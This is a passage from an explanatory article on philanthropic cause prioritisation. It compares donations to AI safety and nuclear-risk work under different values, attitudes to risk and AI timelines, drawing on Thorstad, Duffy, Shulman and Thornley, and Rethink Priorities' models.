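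Adding a fund for cooperation would be harder than adding another one for AI or nuclear weapons, because Rethink Priorities would need an estimate of the cooperation fund's effect on each danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $10 million for dialogues would cut extinction risk from AI by 0.02 basis points, from pandemics by 0.01 and from nuclear weapons by 0.002, for a total of 0.032. A model that classed the dialogues as nuclear work and ignored their other effects would count only a sixteenth of that total.

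The 40% reduction used at launch would also have undervalued such a fund. It was intended for work that an AI catastrophe could make pointless, but dialogues about AI are partly meant to prevent that catastrophe. The newer multipliers could correct this.

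## How do values, attitudes to risk and AI timelines change the ranking?

A donor's values can change the comparison between AI and nuclear work 50-fold, even if the forecasts stay the same. On Ord's figures, AI is 100 times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause an existential catastrophe, but only about twice as likely to kill billions of people. A dislike of failure can matter even more, because it can make projects in either cause look worse than doing nothing. Beliefs about when powerful AI will arrive mostly affect which projects within a cause are worth funding.

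### Why counting future people favours AI

In *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad recalls the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone. For people alive today, the difference is small, about 7.9 billion deaths against 8 billion. But the survivors of the smaller war would probably rebuild, while the larger war would prevent all later generations from existing. Someone who cares about those generations may think the loss of the last 1% matters more than the loss of the other 99%.

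Counting future people strengthens the case for the cause whose disasters more often end in extinction. If a donor counts only extinction, instead of disasters that kill a tenth of humanity, the importance of AI relative to nuclear weapons rises 3.6-fold on the forecasts of the Persuasion Tournament's experts and almost tenfold on those of its superforecasters. Counting future people also strengthens the case for international cooperation, as long as that cooperation reduces the risk from AI.

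### Thorstad's objection

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that believing the risk of extinction is high conflicts with believing that reducing it is enormously valuable, though many people who worry about extinction believe both. If humanity is in great danger from many sources, a project that removes one may only leave people to die from another soon afterwards.

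A simple model shows how this works. Suppose the risk of extinction is the same in every century, and each century that humanity survives is worth one unit. Then:

value of a cut = cut in this century's risk × (1 ÷ risk per century)

If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, surviving this century is worth five centuries of human life on average, including this one. Eliminating this century's risk is worth 0.2 × 5 = 1 century. If the risk is 1% per century, survival is worth 100 centuries, and eliminating this century's risk is worth 0.01 × 100 = 1 century. Even perfect protection for a century is therefore worth only one century of human life. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a full century if the risk is 1%, but only a twentieth of a century if it is 20%.

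This doesn't change the order of AI and nuclear grants for a donor who counts only extinction, because both would save the same future. But it makes extinction less important compared with deaths among the living, which helps nuclear work. In the worked example of impact per dollar, AI led by 15 to 1 on existential risk and by 2.4 to 1 on present lives. If a donor counts both, and each further century adds 10 billion lives, the lead depends on how long humanity can expect to last:

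| Whom the donor counts | Further centuries on average | AI's lead per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Living people only | 0 | 2.4 to 1 |
| Everyone, with a risk of 20% per century | 4 | 8 to 1 |
| Everyone, with a risk of 10% per century | 9 | 10.5 to 1 |
| Everyone, with a risk of 1% per century | 99 | 14 to 1 |

The usual reply to Thorstad is the "time of perils" hypothesis that the risk is high now but will fall sharply if humanity survives. The Cross-Cause Fund's model also relies on this hypothesis. According to a *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, it would require fewer than 50 centuries of high risk, followed by a risk below 1% per century. Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, reports results from a model by her colleague Arvo Muñoz Morán. If the danger passes and the value of each period then grows with the cube of time, as it might if people settled space,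 the future is worth 110 million times as much as it is with constant risk and no growth.

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism*, concludes that the arguments for such a fall in risk are too weak unless they appeal to AI. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, suggests that a benign superintelligence might neutralise the other dangers. It also describes AI as a one-time risk, because superintelligence won't kill people if it is impossible or if they survive its arrival.

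Humanity may also last longer than a pessimist expects even if the risk of extinction is constant. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, whom *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites, thought a common assumption of 0.1% a year was at least ten times too high. Humanity would last 1,000 years on average at 0.1% a year and 10,000 years at 0.01%. Someone who finds both rates equally credible should expect 5,500 years, whereas the average of the two rates would imply only about 1,800.

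If a safe superintelligence would end the dangerous period, AI work is more valuable than nuclear work because research that makes the superintelligence safe also helps to reduce every later risk. The benefit of a nuclear grant depends on how long its effect lasts, because the danger continues for as long as the weapons exist. Clatterbuck says that this duration was one of the strongest influences on the results of Muñoz Morán's model. A measure that Congress overturned after five years was worth much less than one that reduced risk for a century. But a donor who doubts that a superintelligence would protect people has no reason to value AI work more on this basis.

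### If only living people count

Longtermists, people particularly concerned with humanity's long-term future, often argue for preventing catastrophes for the sake of future generations. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on prevention even if future generations don't matter. Starting from Ord's estimates, they put the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people in the next century at 17%. For an American, that means about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

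Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They expect it to cost the United States less than $400 billion and to cut the risk of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would save about 180,000 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years. About four-fifths of the benefit goes to people already alive.

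The 0.1-point figure is the least certain part of this calculation. Shulman and Thornley find it plausible that, across a large set of possible worlds reflecting our uncertainty about our own, the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000. This claim is modest but still a guess. The programme could also pass the test as a whole without each part passing, since nearly all the money goes to biosecurity. Nuclear work and AI safety each get at most $10 billion. On the same values, spending $10 billion on either would break even if it cut the decade's nuclear risk by about 0.3%, or its AI risk by about 0.15%.

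The size of the gap between the two causes is especially important to a donor. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, half his figure for an AI catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley therefore expect nuclear work to rank higher in a policy based on present lives than in a longtermist one. AI safety has about 60 times as much philanthropic money as nuclear work. If returns are logarithmic and the two causes are equally tractable, the next dollar does about 30 times as much good for living people in nuclear work as in AI safety. Under the same assumptions, it reduces existential risk 1.7 times as much in AI safety as in nuclear work.

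Both ratios leave out government spending. The 30-fold lead depends on a nuclear war killing about as many people as an AI catastrophe, which would require a severe nuclear winter. If the war killed a fifth as many, the lead would fall to about sixfold.

International cooperation can make more protection affordable. Suppose a measure costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. It fails a cost-benefit test for the United States alone, because the benefit to Americans is only $646 billion, but it could pass the test for a group of countries that shared the cost.

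A donor can also count a few future generations without counting millions of years. Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities valued only the next 120 to 180 years and compared projects against existential risk with malaria nets. A project had to remove about 1.5 basis points of risk per $1 billion to do ten times as much good as the nets. According to Clatterbuck, researchers usually estimate that effective projects remove between 0.1 and 10 basis points. The worked example's figure of 3.3 for nuclear work is within that range, but its figure of 50 for AI is five times the maximum. Duffy considers results that high implausible. Lowering the AI figure to 10 would cut AI's lead over nuclear work from 15 to 1 to about 3 to 1.

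### Attitudes to risk

Suppose one grant has a 99% chance of saving 10 people and another has a 1% chance of saving 1,200. The long shot has the higher expected impact, 12 lives against 9.9, but many people would choose the safer grant. In Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, Duffy separates three attitudes that could affect such a choice:

- A donor who wants to avoid the worst gives extra weight to the worst states of the world, such as human extinction.
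- A donor with difference-making risk aversion especially dislikes spending money that achieves nothing or does harm.
- A donor with ambiguity aversion avoids bets when the probabilities are poorly known.

Duffy applied these attitudes to two hypothetical projects to reduce existential risk. The bolder project could achieve more, but was less likely to have any effect and more likely to do harm. The table gives her results for the versions whose effects last 10,000 to 100,000 years. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of good per $1,000, and a score of −3 means a loss of more than 1,000 units. The units differ between attitudes, so the scores are best compared within a row.

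| Donor's attitude | Bolder project | Safer project | Malaria nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral towards risk | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Wants to avoid the worst | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Wants to avoid the worst and strongly dislikes ambiguity | −4 | 3 | 1 |
| Values lower risk but strongly dislikes ambiguity | −5 | 4 | 1 |
| Values only catastrophes prevented; moderate difference-making aversion | −5 | −3 | 1 |

In the last row, a mild aversion to risk makes even the safer project worse than nothing. A risk-neutral donor would choose at least a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people over saving 10 for certain. Duffy found that a donor who required at least a 3% chance would reject all of her existential risk projects. One rule that fits this donor is to raise every chance of success to the power of 1.31, so that 3% counts as 1%. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction then counts as one in 72 million,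 while a tiny chance of causing extinction counts as 1.31 times its real size. With chances this small, a project that was ten times as likely to prevent extinction as to cause it would still look harmful to this donor.

The safer project does well if the donor values reducing the probability of a disaster, whether or not the disaster would have happened. This seems a more reasonable standard for small grants than whether they actually prevent a disaster, because a single grant is unlikely to prevent a nuclear war and nobody could tell if it did.

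Duffy did not label either project as AI or nuclear work, and both causes include projects of each kind. Clatterbuck gave some examples, which she warned were speculative. She rated AI governance and safety tests as fairly safe, a pause in AI development as riskier because less careful developers might get ahead, and work on new AI abilities as riskier still. She also warned that a law meant to prevent nuclear war could make it more likely, because people's reactions are hard to predict. Most diplomacy involves the same uncertainty.

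Risk aversion gives a donor more reason to avoid particular projects than to leave a cause. In the study of the next few generations, even slight difference-making aversion made a project worse than doing nothing if there was a 45% chance that any effect it had would be harmful. Most of the plausible projects with a 10% chance of harm passed at least one version of the test.

Donors who want to avoid the worst outcomes may have reason to look beyond extinction. Clatterbuck thinks a long and miserable future, for example under an AI dictatorship, could be worse. Donors who agree have more reason to fund work on who controls advanced AI, including international agreements, and less reason to judge AI grants only by the deaths they prevent.

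### What a cautious donor would fund

The Donor Compass walkthrough shows how much caution can matter. A risk-neutral donor who values the distant future gives an entire $10 million budget to the biosecurity fund. Rethink Priorities then changes only the donor's risk profile, to "upside-sceptical", which gives little or no weight to the most optimistic simulations.

The donor's values and the forecasts are the same as before, but the biosecurity, nuclear and AI funds now all have negative scores, and GiveWell receives the whole $10 million. The nuclear fund still ranks above the AI fund, whose score is about 50 times as far below zero.

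Larger budgets and mixed views produce less extreme results. If a donor with $100 million gives the sceptical profile 30% of the weight and spends each view's share of the budget according to that view, the nuclear fund receives $30 million, the biosecurity fund $40 million and GiveWell $30 million. A neutral donor would give the nuclear fund $40 million. In the last example, 40% of the money follows views that value animal welfare, and the nuclear fund's share falls to $18 million.

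The nuclear fund gets between 40% and 43% of the money for catastrophic risks in all three cases. Adding cautious or animal-focused views reduces the total for these risks but hardly changes each fund's share of it. The AI fund still gets nothing, because it ranks below the other two funds under the neutral view and none of the three merits money under the sceptical view.

### When will powerful AI arrive?

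Forecasts of when AI will match people at most tasks vary by decades. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2022 survey in which AI researchers gave even odds of this happening by 2059, but they also cite Ord's estimate of even odds by 2120. Coefficient Giving now plans for the possibility that AI will transform society within a few years.

Short timelines count against slow projects. Suppose a research grant produces results in two years and a diplomatic programme in eight, and that either is useless if transformative AI arrives first. If AI has a 3% chance of arriving each year, the research has a 94% chance of being in time and the diplomacy 78%. If the annual chance is 20%, those figures fall to 64% and 17%, which cuts the value of the diplomacy relative to the research by about two-thirds.

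Some diplomatic work is fast enough to avoid most of this loss. Exercises for the new US-China incident channel could take place within months. Shulman and Thornley also recommend that governments promise to keep AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons, and agree not to launch cyberattacks on one another's systems. A government could make the promise about AI without waiting for a treaty.

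Shorter AI timelines have a mixed effect on the case for nuclear work. If powerful AI would end or completely change the nuclear danger, then the sooner it arrives, the less time a policy that permanently lowered that danger would have to do good. At a 20% yearly chance of arrival, the average wait is five years, compared with 33 years at 3%. The policy would do as much good in five years as in 33 only if each of those five years were nearly seven times as dangerous.

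A race to build AI could make nuclear weapons more dangerous if a state feared losing its nuclear deterrent. Shulman and Thornley note that most nuclear risk may come from technologies that create this fear. A donor who expects such a race soon has more reason to fund crisis communication and less reason to fund long-term disarmament. A nuclear war could also make AI research pointless. In Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty*, alignment work is worth much less if a nuclear war is coming soon, but much more if alignment would make that war less likely.

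Raising the Cross-Cause Fund's discount on work outside AI from the original 40% to 90% barely helped the AI fund, partly because the AI fund has a negative score under views skeptical of optimistic simulations. GiveWell's score is about 2,000 even after a 90% cut, so GiveWell still wins. The discount also leaves the order of the other funds unchanged because it cuts all their scores by the same percentage.

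The AI fund can gain money only under views that already value it. Even under those views, cutting the nuclear and biosecurity funds' scores by 90% only brings them down to about the AI fund's level, and the money would then be split among the three because of diminishing returns. The newer version of Rethink Priorities' model has separate multipliers, so a donor worried about a race could raise the nuclear fund's score, but the same number would apply to both fast crisis work and slow treaty work.

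### Should a donor split the money?

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* that avoiding risk and disliking ambiguity can each be a good reason to divide donations. Suppose two unrelated projects each have a 10% chance of success, and a successful project saves one life per $1,000 donated. A donor who gives $1 million to one project has a 10% chance of saving anyone. Splitting the money raises that chance to 19% and still saves 100 lives in expectation. If the second project had only a 9% chance, splitting would save five fewer lives in expectation, but a cautious donor could reasonably accept that because it would still almost double the chance of saving someone.

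Splitting money between AI and nuclear work gives a donor little reassurance of making a difference. If each grant has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe, funding both gives at most a two-in-a-million chance. Both could also fail for the same reason, such as a collapse in US-China relations. A donor who badly wants that reassurance would do better to combine one of them with something reliable, such as malaria nets. Rethink Priorities built a tool for comparing such portfolios, because a grant that looks too risky alone may be acceptable as part of a larger set.

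Large funders have another reason to divide their money, since their grants use up the best opportunities. They may also want to act on several moral views at once, which Coefficient Giving calls worldview diversification. A newsletter by Klemin for the organisation lists this practice among the ideas essential to its grantmaking.

Neither reason applies as strongly to a small donor. With logarithmic returns, a $10,000 gift to a field that receives $30 million a year lowers the value of the next dollar by about 0.03%. If nuclear work was even 1% better than AI work before the gift, it is still better afterwards, so the next $10,000 should go there too. Being unsure which is better doesn't change this, because expected impact already accounts for the uncertainty. Other donors fund both causes, so a small donor who gives everything to one doesn't leave the other without support.

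The case for giving everything to the best option is strong for a small, risk-neutral donor who accepts one set of values. It is weaker for someone who cares how likely their own money is to help, or who thinks that future generations and living people each deserve a share of the budget. Such a donor could give part to AI safety for the long-term future and part to nuclear work for people alive today, while accepting that under a single calculation, all of it would go to one cause.
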